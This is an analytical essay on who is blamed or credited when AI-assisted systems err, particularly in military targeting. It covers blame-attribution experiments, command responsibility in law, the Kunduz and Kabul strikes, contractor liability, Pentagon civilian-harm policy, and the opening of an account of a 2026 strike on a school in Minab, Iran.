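Longin and colleagues also ran a control experiment with 194 people, in which an ordinary warning device replaced the AI and the story always ended in a crash. Being active did not raise the device's responsibility rating, whereas it had raised the AI's by 47 points. This is good evidence that the label "AI" matters, particularly since participants described both systems as tools. It is less clear that only an AI reduces the driver's responsibility. The driver's rating was 17 points lower when the ordinary device was active, compared with 28 points lower when the AI was, although the main statistical test did not find the 17-point drop significant. The experiment also had no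 version in which the ordinary device helped avoid a crash, so people might give such a device extra credit too.

Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Longin and colleagues suggest that people may see advisers as more in control of good outcomes than of bad ones, a pattern that earlier researchers found with human advisers. Alternatively, people may blame an agent only if they believe it had intentions, but praise it either way. The experiment did not test either explanation.

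### Whether the human keeps the blame

Experiments on military failures have produced results that seem to conflict. For *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. They varied how much of the work a drone did without its operator, and asked about a mistake that killed civilians. People blamed the operator less when the drone was more autonomous. Their trust in the drone's reliability hardly changed, so greater trust does not seem to explain why they blamed the operator less.

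On this evidence, how much blame a human receives depends on how autonomous the machine is. AI decision-support systems are near the human-controlled end of that range, because a person still approves the strike. This implies that the public would blame a commander who acted on an AI finding more than the operator of a highly autonomous drone.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked participants directly about the commander. They based the story participants read on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow argued that when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a human did it, there may be no one we can justly hold responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility.

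In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human in half the versions and an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other half. After exclusions, 307 people in three countries rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility on seven-point scales. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

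| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| AI pilot less responsible than human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General more responsible with an AI pilot | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

People thought the bombing equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or a machine. The average responsibility they assigned to the general and the pilot together did not differ significantly, so they left no gap in responsibility. When the pilot was a machine, they assigned less responsibility to the pilot and more to the general, but they still held that general less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb. They also held the AI responsible, with average ratings above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to it in Japan.

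At one point in their discussion, Kneer and Christen say that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems, but the ratings in their experiment showed the opposite. They also cite Feier and colleagues, who found that superiors could escape punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a person. That finding and the ratings could both be true, because rating someone as responsible is different from deciding to punish them.

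In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz used a third military scenario, which had no obvious culprit. They adapted the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a missile strike would stop terrorists preparing a suicide attack but might kill a child. The commanders had approved the strike, and a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then launched or canceled it. Participants rated how much blame the decision deserved on a scale from 0 to 100.

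Most people wanted the strike to go ahead, whoever was deciding, so they generally blamed the decision-maker more for canceling than for launching. Once the researchers removed this general preference, the human pilot received 7.2 points more blame for canceling than for launching, while the artificial agents received 7.2 points less. The effect was small (d = 0.22, 720 participants). It appeared again in a second experiment with 549 people, at 9.6 points in each direction (d = 0.26).

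Malle and colleagues think people see a human pilot as part of the chain of command. The pilot can justify launching by pointing to the approval, but has less excuse for defying it. People don't seem to see an artificial agent as part of that chain. To test this explanation, they ran a third experiment with 556 people and gave some of the human pilots full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot had received over 20 points more blame for canceling than for launching, but the difference was 8.5 points for the pilot with full authority. The reduction just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

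These averages exclude people who rejected the idea that a machine could make moral decisions. In the first experiment, they were 29 percent of those who read about the AI and 51 percent of those who read about the drone. Most of them had given the machine little or no blame, so a real public, which would include such people, would blame the machine less on average.

The clearest evidence that people hold a human more responsible because the human's teammate is an AI comes from experiments about bank loans. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which about 1,800 people were told about a two-member team that processed loans. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from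 0 to 100. They gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was a human colleague, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.71.

Participants gave the human more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human colleague, but not always more than they gave the AI. In the first experiment, they imagined themselves on the team and took 48 points of responsibility with an AI partner, compared with 41 with a colleague, so they assigned slightly over half to the AI. In the other three experiments, the human's share with an AI partner was between 56 and 66 points. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan in advance, but the effect had the same direction in all four.

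Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such difference between humans and machines. Across three studies, 628 people read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted on their own. Participants put more blame on the one that had broken a norm than on the one that had followed a norm, regardless of which was the human. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

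### Why the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the fact that the researchers compared different things.

| Experiment | Human who was judged | Compared with | Result for the first human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longin and colleagues | Driver with an active AI | Driver with an inactive AI | Less responsible |
| Zwald and colleagues | Operator of a more autonomous drone | Operator of a less autonomous drone | Less blame |
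| Kneer and Christen | General who sent an AI pilot | General who sent a human pilot | More responsible |
| Malle and colleagues | Pilot who canceled a strike | AI or drone that canceled it | More blame |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Bank employee with an AI partner | Bank employee with a human partner | More responsible |
| Meier and colleagues | Human who broke a norm | Machine that broke a norm | No difference |

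For both Kneer and Christen's general and Nyilasy's bank employee, replacing a human partner with an AI shifted responsibility to the remaining human. The lower blame for Zwald's operator does not contradict this, because Zwald's study compared two machines with different degrees of autonomy, with no human colleague in either case.

Autonomy is also the explanation with the best experimental support. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which hacking bank accounts causes financial losses. They varied who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the means. In another experiment they swapped the roles, with the AI giving the instruction and the human doing the hacking. Each of the two experiments had about 160 participants, who separately rated the human's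 and the AI's blame from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human told the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Human told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI told the human to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI told the human to make money, and the human chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

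When the AI chose to hack and did the hacking itself, people blamed it more than the human. In the other three versions, they blamed the human more. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference, so blame does not rise steadily with autonomy. When the AI does the hacking, its blame seems to depend on whether it chose to or was told to. The human also received more blame than the AI in the same position. An AI that followed an order to hack received 47 points of blame, while a human who followed the same order from an AI received 87.

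The version in which the AI tells a human to hack is the closest to AI decision support, because the software proposes an act and a person carries it out. It suggests that observers would put most of the blame on the commander but still blame the AI a good deal. But the person in the story knew that hacking was a crime, whereas a commander who acts on a false finding believes the building is a headquarters. People may be more forgiving of someone whom the software misled, which this experiment did not test.

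Nyilasy and colleagues also attribute their effect to autonomy. In their second experiment, participants thought the human had more freedom to act than the AI did, and this perception accounted statistically for a little under half of the extra responsibility. This evidence is weaker than that from the hacking experiments because the researchers measured perceived autonomy instead of varying it. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, on similar sliders, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

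Roles explain some results that autonomy alone does not. Kneer and Christen's participants held a general more responsible for sending an AI pilot than for sending a human one, even though the general had no more control over the AI pilot and arguably had less. People may think that someone who sends a machine into battle takes on a duty to answer for it. In Meier and colleagues' stories, the human and the machine acted independently, with neither in charge of the other. That could be why they found no difference between the two, while Kneer and Christen found medium to large differences.

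Blame also depends on whether people know who made the mistake. Meier's participants knew who had broken the norm and blamed that agent. Nyilasy's participants knew only that the team had made an error, and seem to have assumed by default that the human could have intervened. After a strike on the wrong building, the public may not know for months whether the error came from the detection model, the database or an analyst. If people reason as they did in the banking experiments, they will lean toward blaming the humans until an investigation identifies the source, at which point the blame may shift.

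The experiments about failures all described bad outcomes, so whether the outcome was good or bad can't explain why their results disagree. The lack of good outcomes also limits what they can show about differences between credit and blame. Kneer and Christen, for example, did not include a version in which the AI pilot destroyed the factory as ordered, so their results can't show whether the general would have gained credit for choosing the AI.

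Small changes of wording can alter a result. In their third experiment, Malle and colleagues called the drone "autonomous" only once instead of throughout. The difference in blame between the drone and the human pilot shrank to d = 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Whether news reports call the same software an "AI targeting system" or a "database tool" might similarly affect readers' judgments, although none of these experiments used news reports.

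The form of the question also affects how people assign responsibility. Nyilasy's slider forced people to take responsibility from one team member to give it to the other. When people can rate each party separately, the total is not fixed. Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, asked university students about failures of automation, and their ratings for the operator, the developer and the AI totalled more than 100 percent. In the driving experiment, the active AI gained 137 points when the driver avoided the crash, while the driver lost only 43. People can therefore blame an AI without blaming the commander less.

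Adding more parties to the story can still reduce the human's share of the blame. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, ratings of the user fell, but those of the AI hardly changed. In another version, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user fell from 50 to 28 when the user had asked only for money, but changed little when the user had ordered the hacking. This could matter for a system such as Maven, which combines detection models, a language model and a contractor's platform, since a detailed account of these parts might draw attention away from the officer. But a commander who orders a strike may be more like the user who ordered the hacking.

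In *Who is controlling whom?*, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) ask whether people blame human supervisors for mistakes the supervisors could not have caught. They describe an experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues on rescue and military decisions, in which participants trusted an AI more than a human expert but held it less morally responsible. If this is typical, the person supervising a trusted system is likely to get the blame that people won't give the system. Christen and colleagues say such a person risks becoming a "moral scapegoat," an idea close to the moral crumple zone, in which a human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

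Christen and colleagues imagine an AI that must choose where to bring down a terrorist's drone and picks a park with few people in it. The supervisor agrees, not knowing that a kindergarten is holding a party there. They expect people to blame the supervisor, who could hardly have questioned the choice in time. They did not measure this, but another of their experiments suggests that such errors are hard to foresee. Participants watched the beginnings of simulated moon landings and predicted whether each would succeed. They predicted correctly for 68 percent of the landings by a human expert and 58 percent of those by an AI, and did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI.

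Christen and colleagues propose reversing the order, so that a human decides first and the AI objects if it detects a likely mistake. The human would then have made a real choice, so blaming them would be fairer. Christen and colleagues did not test whether observers would agree.

### How people judge their own part

People who worked with an AI may judge the outcome differently from observers, and their judgments give some support to the idea that the AI gets the blame for failures while the human takes the credit for successes. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, by Gall and Stanton, describes an experiment in which Lei and Rau paired people with a small humanoid robot that acted as their subordinate, peer or supervisor. People took more of the responsibility for successes than they gave the robot, whatever its rank. They did the same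 for failures when the robot was a subordinate or peer, but gave the robot more of the responsibility when it was their supervisor. Hinds and colleagues had found a similar pattern for blame in 2004.

An AI decision-support system is formally a subordinate, because the commander can reject its findings. Going by Lei and Rau's results, a commander would therefore accept responsibility for both good and bad outcomes. In practice, though, the system may determine which targets an analyst sees and in what order. An analyst who works through its list all day could come to see it more as a supervisor, and might blame it more readily than the commander would.

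Gall and Stanton's own experiment points to the same conclusion, but it had only 31 participants, all civilians. They guided aircraft past enemy fire in a computer game, with an AI teammate that had a rank of one, two or three stars and looked either human or machine-like. They accepted more of the blame for failures when the teammate had a lower rank and looked more human. Military officers, who deal with rank every day, might react to it more strongly, or they might not take a cartoon character's rank seriously.

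In the fourth banking experiment, some people imagined being the employee and others judged an employee from outside. With an AI partner, people gave themselves 56 points of responsibility, while observers gave the employee 64. With a human partner, the figures were 45 and 55. People judged themselves more leniently than observers did, by a similar amount with either partner. An officer and the public could disagree about how responsible the officer was for a failed strike for this reason alone, even if both thought that working with an AI made the human more responsible.

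Those participants only imagined a mistake at a bank. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, describes an experiment in which cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They made these decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

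The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, without asking about it directly. Psychologists often do this by having people estimate the delay between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter to people who feel they caused the effect. The cadets' implicit sense of agency was stronger in the morally difficult cases, so they may have felt closely connected to their hardest decisions even though they reported less responsibility when an AI advised them.

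The decline in reported responsibility agrees with the academy's experiment on time pressure, in which AI advice also lowered it slightly. No cadet in either experiment had to explain a real death to an investigator. Having to do so could make people either more willing to assign some of the responsibility to the software or more ashamed to.

The Belgian cadets felt less responsible with an AI than when deciding alone, while the imagined bank employees took more responsibility with an AI than with a colleague. These results are compatible because the comparisons differ. An officer with an AI adviser may feel less responsible than one who decides alone, but more responsible than one who gets the same advice from another officer.

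## Who is held responsible in law and in practice

An officer with an AI adviser may feel slightly less responsible for a strike, but the formal rules do not reduce the officer's responsibility. Under US Navy Regulations, a captain is responsible for the ship even while asleep. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter by Filler from a US Defense Department institute, applies the same rule to AI. Commanders may delegate work to subordinates or software, but they remain responsible for the decision to use force.

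The Navy has enforced this rule against a captain whose ship's equipment contributed to an accident. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Crootof attributes the accident to a confusing navigation interface, and the Navy later decided to replace its touchscreen throttles with physical ones. The captain still pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, received a reprimand and retired.

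Loss of confidence is enough for a superior to remove a commander, but a criminal conviction requires proof of personal fault, and the standard for war crimes is high.

### When a wrong strike is a crime

If the building marked as a headquarters turns out to be a school, a prosecutor could charge the commander who approved the strike with committing a crime or with responsibility for a crime by subordinates.

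To convict a commander for their own act, the prosecutor would have to show what the commander intended or knew. Bo writes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS are autonomous weapons systems) that war crimes of this kind require direct intent, citing a decision of the International Criminal Court. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, meaning going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk that the people there are civilians. The United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court and tries its own troops under military law. Its courts-martial can also convict people of lesser offenses, such as dereliction of duty, for which negligence is enough.

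Courts judge commanders on what they knew at the time. The German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because the destruction had seemed necessary given the information he had. What lawyers call the Rendulic rule keeps outcome bias out of the verdict and protects a commander who acted reasonably on a false report, whether a person or a program produced it.

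Command responsibility covers crimes by subordinates that the commander knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish. It doesn't apply unless a subordinate committed a crime. An analyst who honestly confirmed a wrong label committed no crime, so the commander had none to prevent or punish. The software can't count as the subordinate instead, because a program cannot commit a crime.

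An honest mistake based on a wrong AI assessment therefore usually creates neither kind of liability, but it could if the commander knew how unreliable the system was. A commander who knew that the detection model's flags were right only 27 percent of the time, and approved strikes on unchecked flags in a city, would risk a charge of recklessness. If the commander had heard only the developer's claim of 95 percent accuracy, and nobody had measured the local rate, the same strikes would look much more like honest mistakes. Commanders may therefore be legally safer without the test results, which gives them a reason to avoid testing.

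Filler would remove this advantage of ignorance by holding that a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it." This is a proposed professional standard, however, and breaking it would not by itself be a war crime.

Bo predicts that prosecutors will rely more on what commanders knew about the risks and on failures to supervise, because the human role is increasingly to supervise. When Bo wrote, nobody had brought a war crimes prosecution over an AI-enabled targeting system.

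### What the state owes

A state is responsible for violations of international law by its armed forces, even if no court convicts an individual. It can therefore be responsible when several people each made a small error and none of them was criminally at fault, provided there was a violation, such as a failure to take feasible precautions before the strike. Talbert and Wolfendale's *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* quotes the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who points out that killing a civilian by mistake does not in itself violate the law of war if the attackers followed all the rules.

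Crootof calls this a loophole for accidents. Even when a court finds a violation, victims have no guarantee of compensation. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting legal liability.

### Kunduz and Kabul

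Two US strikes in Afghanistan in which AI had no reported role give an idea of what usually happens after a mistake.

On October 3, 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz and killed at least 42 people. According to CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region, the aircrew had meant to hit an insurgent-controlled site about 400 meters away. Investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and concluded that neither the aircrew nor the ground force knew the gunship was firing on a hospital. The investigators attributed the strike to human error, compounded by process and equipment failures.

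Despite the equipment failures, the investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, for possible discipline, though nobody faced criminal charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reported that one officer lost a command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counseling and two had to retrain. CENTCOM adds that three aircrew members faced boards that reviewed their flight certification.

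General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. CENTCOM said these violations were not war crimes because that label is typically reserved for intentional acts. This is the narrow reading of the law, which excludes the recklessness standard that the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted.

On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike on a car in Kabul killed three men and seven children. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. The strike team watched the car for eight hours and became convinced that its driver was about to attack. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarizes a classified inquiry into the strike by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general. He found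 errors of execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, but no violation of law.

Said left discipline to the chain of command. The generals in charge of Central Command and Special Operations Command recommended only changes to procedure, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendations, according to Army Times' *No military personnel will be punished for Afghanistan air strike* (2021). The Pentagon's spokesman said the strike had not resulted from "negligence, misconduct or poor leadership." In September, Kenneth McKenzie, the general in charge of Central Command, had publicly taken full responsibility for the strike. He stayed in command until he retired the next spring.

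| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People killed | At least 42 | 10 |
| Mistake | Hospital taken for an insurgent site | Civilian's car taken for an attacker's |
| Official finding on the law of war | Some personnel violated it | No violation |
| People disciplined | 16 | None |
| Criminal charges | None | None |
| Payments | To more than 170 people and families | Not yet complete in December 2021 |

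The military disciplined 16 people after the hospital strike and none after the Kabul strike, although in both cases the people who fired sincerely believed they had the right target. The kind of mistake may partly explain the difference. The military kept a no-strike list that could have identified the hospital, and Campbell later had it loaded into aircraft systems before takeoff. In Kabul, the team mostly misinterpreted what it saw. Staff may likewise face more discipline for missing an AI error that a standard check could have caught than for missing one that took better judgment to catch, although two cases are too few to establish this.

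The mistaken strikes in Kunduz and Kabul ended without prosecutions, so the lack of a prosecution after a mistaken AI-informed strike would not by itself show that AI helps commanders escape accountability. Researchers would have to compare similar mistakes made with and without AI. Outsiders can't easily do this because the military removed the names from the public Kunduz report and classified the Kabul report.

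Talbert and Wolfendale argue that few such strikes deserve the name "honest mistake", because people can be to blame for harm they did not foresee if they would have foreseen it had they cared enough about the victims. They also cite the political scientist Neta Crawford, who found that civilian deaths rose and fell as the US military changed its rules of engagement and procedures, which means these deaths are not simply an unavoidable part of war.

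Disregard is harder to show in a particular person. The team in Kabul feared a second bombing, and fear can distort judgment even in someone who cares a great deal about civilians. The argument is stronger against the people who design the process. A commander who sets a pace that leaves 72 seconds for each decision does so in advance, with time to think about the errors it will cause.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

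Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because their makers and users can no longer fully predict what the machines will do and so lack the control that responsibility requires. Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, reasoning that the programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

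One reply to Sparrow's argument is that commanders who choose to use an unpredictable weapon can fairly be held responsible for the result, provided they understood the odds and were free to refuse. Sparrow's argument applies less directly to AI decision support, because the commander approves each target. It becomes somewhat stronger when approval takes a few seconds and the commander cannot check the AI's label for the target.

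The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller accepts that criminal law has a gap but denies that this counts against autonomous weapons. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle, sincerely believing that it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime either. Heller thinks the gap matters only if machines widen it, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

Bo replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that Heller's comparison between humans and machines is hard to make. Armed forces mostly combine the two, so errors by one lead to errors by the other, and there are no good statistics on how often people misidentify targets unaided. Bo also cites work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless, because the commander trusted the file and the staff who prepared it thought the commander wanted a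 low casualty estimate. AI adds people and handovers to that process.

Kunduz and Kabul support Heller's point that the gap is older than AI. Without the error rates that Bo says are missing, it is also as hard to show that AI makes things worse as that it makes them better. But even if Heller is right about accuracy, fewer errors per strike can mean more errors in total. Suppose a staff working without AI picks the wrong target in 10 of 100 strikes, and AI halves that rate but lets the force strike ten times as often. There would be 50 mistaken strikes instead of 10, and most of them would probably be honest mistakes that no court could punish.

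### Operators as crumple zones

The researcher Madeleine Elish fears that the wrong person will be held responsible. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator likewise takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. Elish found that in aviation, control moved increasingly to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

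Something similar may have happened in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The police had found that the driver was streaming a television show at the time. The best general reply to Elish's idea is that an operator who neglected a real chance to prevent the harm, as this driver did, deserves some of the blame.

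The military disciplined people from the aircrew up to a general after the Kunduz strike and punished nobody after the Kabul strike, so neither fits Elish's pattern well. Commanders also have more power than pilots or safety drivers to refuse a system or demand a slower review. Junior analysts have less, and the people who click through a list of targets under a deadline seem most likely to become crumple zones.

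According to Filler, senior leaders can use AI as "moral insulation", because confidence scores and automatic checks make a strike feel technically authorized. If the strike goes wrong, they can say they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent it, which pushes accountability down to the operators. But Filler thinks AI could also strengthen accountability, because its logs may record what information the staff saw and which options they rejected in more detail than anyone would remember.

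Such records can expose errors, but they have limits. In the Vincennes case, the ship's data tapes showed that the airliner was climbing when the crew reported a descent, but the Pentagon still cleared the crew. A log can also show that an officer opened an image but not whether the officer examined it, and officers who know about the log can open images just to leave a trace. Armed forces usually control the logs and can classify them. Filler acknowledges that recording a decision doesn't create accountability unless someone acts on the record.

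Filler also warns that a commander who refuses a more precise AI system to keep a clear conscience accepts avoidable harm. This is a fair challenge to critics of military AI, but it depends on evidence that the system is more precise where the commander would use it.

### Compensation without a culprit

Crootof proposes that governments compensate civilians whom an attack harms by accident, without having to find a guilty person. Families would get formal recognition and some redress, and governments would have a financial reason to prevent mistakes. This especially suits AI errors, because nobody would have to establish whether the detection model, the old database or the analyst was most at fault.

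Compensation could turn civilian deaths into an ordinary cost of war. Taxpayers would pay, and the officers who approved the strike might not notice. Even generous payments would be a weak deterrent for a military that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Governments would also have to agree to accept claims against them, and much of the evidence would be classified.

Still, payment is currently at the military's discretion. After Kunduz, the Pentagon also approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital, while the families in Kabul were still waiting for payment more than three months after the strike there. A fixed right to compensation would at least make such payments less dependent on publicity. Crootof proposes it as an addition to criminal law, so prosecutors could still charge someone who had acted recklessly.

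### What protects the suppliers

The company that built the software is also unlikely to pay. Crootof writes that the US government indemnifies military contractors against product liability, which leaves taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians to bear the consequences of defects.

American courts have also protected contractors by blocking lawsuits. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter. The Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the government and companies that had helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the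 claims because the deaths resulted from wartime combat.

The *Koohi* ruling would be a serious obstacle for anyone suing the maker of an AI targeting system after a mistaken strike. The *Boyle* conditions fit such systems less well, because a company may design a language model for the general public and later sell it to the military without the government ever approving detailed specifications. The third condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose known weaknesses. But according to Crootof, Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon later labeled its model a supply chain risk. Other suppliers might conclude that disclosing weaknesses hurts their business.

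There is a case for protecting suppliers from lawsuits, since they don't choose the targets or know the local conditions, and fear of being sued could keep capable companies out of defense work. The military can also refuse to buy an unreliable product, but only if it tests the product well enough to find the problems. Protecting suppliers therefore makes the Pentagon's own testing more important.

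### The civilian-harm program

In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon began the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program. It put specialists in commands around the world, and Congress required parts of it by law. In *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, Fadel and Bowman (2026) describe how the specialists watched who entered and left a building to determine whether it was, for example, a military headquarters or a school. Crootof cites research showing that misidentification had caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, so this work addressed a common cause of that harm.

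Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since dismantled most of the program. In early 2025 he asked the military's top commanders whether to cut 65 percent of the staff, keep one small central office or end the program. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, nine chose the 65 percent cut, the mildest option, and two rejected all three. Central Command wanted to keep its full staff of 16 and warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification". By the start of the war against Iran, it had one person left, and the whole program had shrunk from a little under 200 people to around two dozen.

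The program's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and collected data, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the center also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Faster assessments could help such a small staff, but without good records of past harm, it will be harder to tell whether the assistant or AI targeting is making mistakes more or less common.

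The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) examined whether the Pentagon was carrying out the program as its own plan required, and criticized how it made the cuts. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the inspector general found progress until 2025, and that officials then began shutting down parts of the program without announcing a decision. As a result, the department might not be complying with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires, according to a passage quoted in Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganization and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm. The Army had earlier argued that the program was redundant.

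In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restoring the program with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size. They would handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Fadel and Bowman reported on August 31 that Hegseth had not yet approved the proposal, and no later decision appears to be public. In September the United States did not attend a meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it had helped found, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*.

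The Pentagon still counts some civilian deaths. It acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, which excludes deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Fadel and Bowman's sources said scores of incidents in the war against Iran, many of them involving Israeli strikes, deserved at least an initial review. With so few specialists, many reviews may end before anyone examines who made the mistake and whether AI had a part in it.

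### Who takes the credit

Officials have been more willing to discuss AI's role in the pace of the strikes on Iran. Michael "Erik" Kurilla, the retired general who led Central Command during the 2025 bombing of Iran, said in April 2026 that "we built a system" that could strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. He said his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using the system and improving it every day. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave the software more of the credit and called Maven "revolutionary". Palantir posted the video of his remarks, so the company could benefit from an official's praise without making the claim itself.

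Lyngaas, who reported both statements, also cited unnamed sources who said that Claude had sifted data and flagged possible targets in Iran much faster than people could. Their account supports the claim that the military used AI and that it saved time. None of these statements shows how many targets US forces would have struck without AI. The number also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how strong Iran's air defenses were. Kurilla described a buildup over a decade and a half that began with data analytics, later added AI, and included more people to review the targets. A high count doesn't establish success, because it would include any strikes on the wrong building.

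The claims about Venezuela have less evidence behind them. US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on January 3, 2026. At a press conference afterward, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited months of intelligence work and a force of more than 150 aircraft. The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic declined to comment on whether this was true. The report did not establish what Claude did, which could have been anything from summarizing documents to helping find Maduro. There is no public evidence that the raid would have failed without Claude.

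In these examples, officials praise AI for speed while insisting that humans make the decisions. Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions." The two positions are consistent because software can speed up work that a person still approves. Together they also let the Pentagon promote the technology after a success and point to human control after a failure, much as participants in the driving experiment gave an AI more credit than blame.

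Commanders get credit more formally, through medals and promotions. Will Rogers received the Legion of Merit in 1990 for his service as captain of the Vincennes, less than two years after his ship shot down the airliner. A commander who rejects a wrong AI finding is much harder to reward, because the strike never happens and nobody learns that the commander was right unless someone later checks the target.

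## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the first day of the war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and US records wrongly listed it as military. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. Most public knowledge of the error comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts of AI's part in it have changed since March.

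### The strike and the death toll

February 28, 2026, was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) pieces together the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children early. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father had left with his son about ten minutes before he heard the explosions. Two young relatives had stayed behind to wait for their own father.

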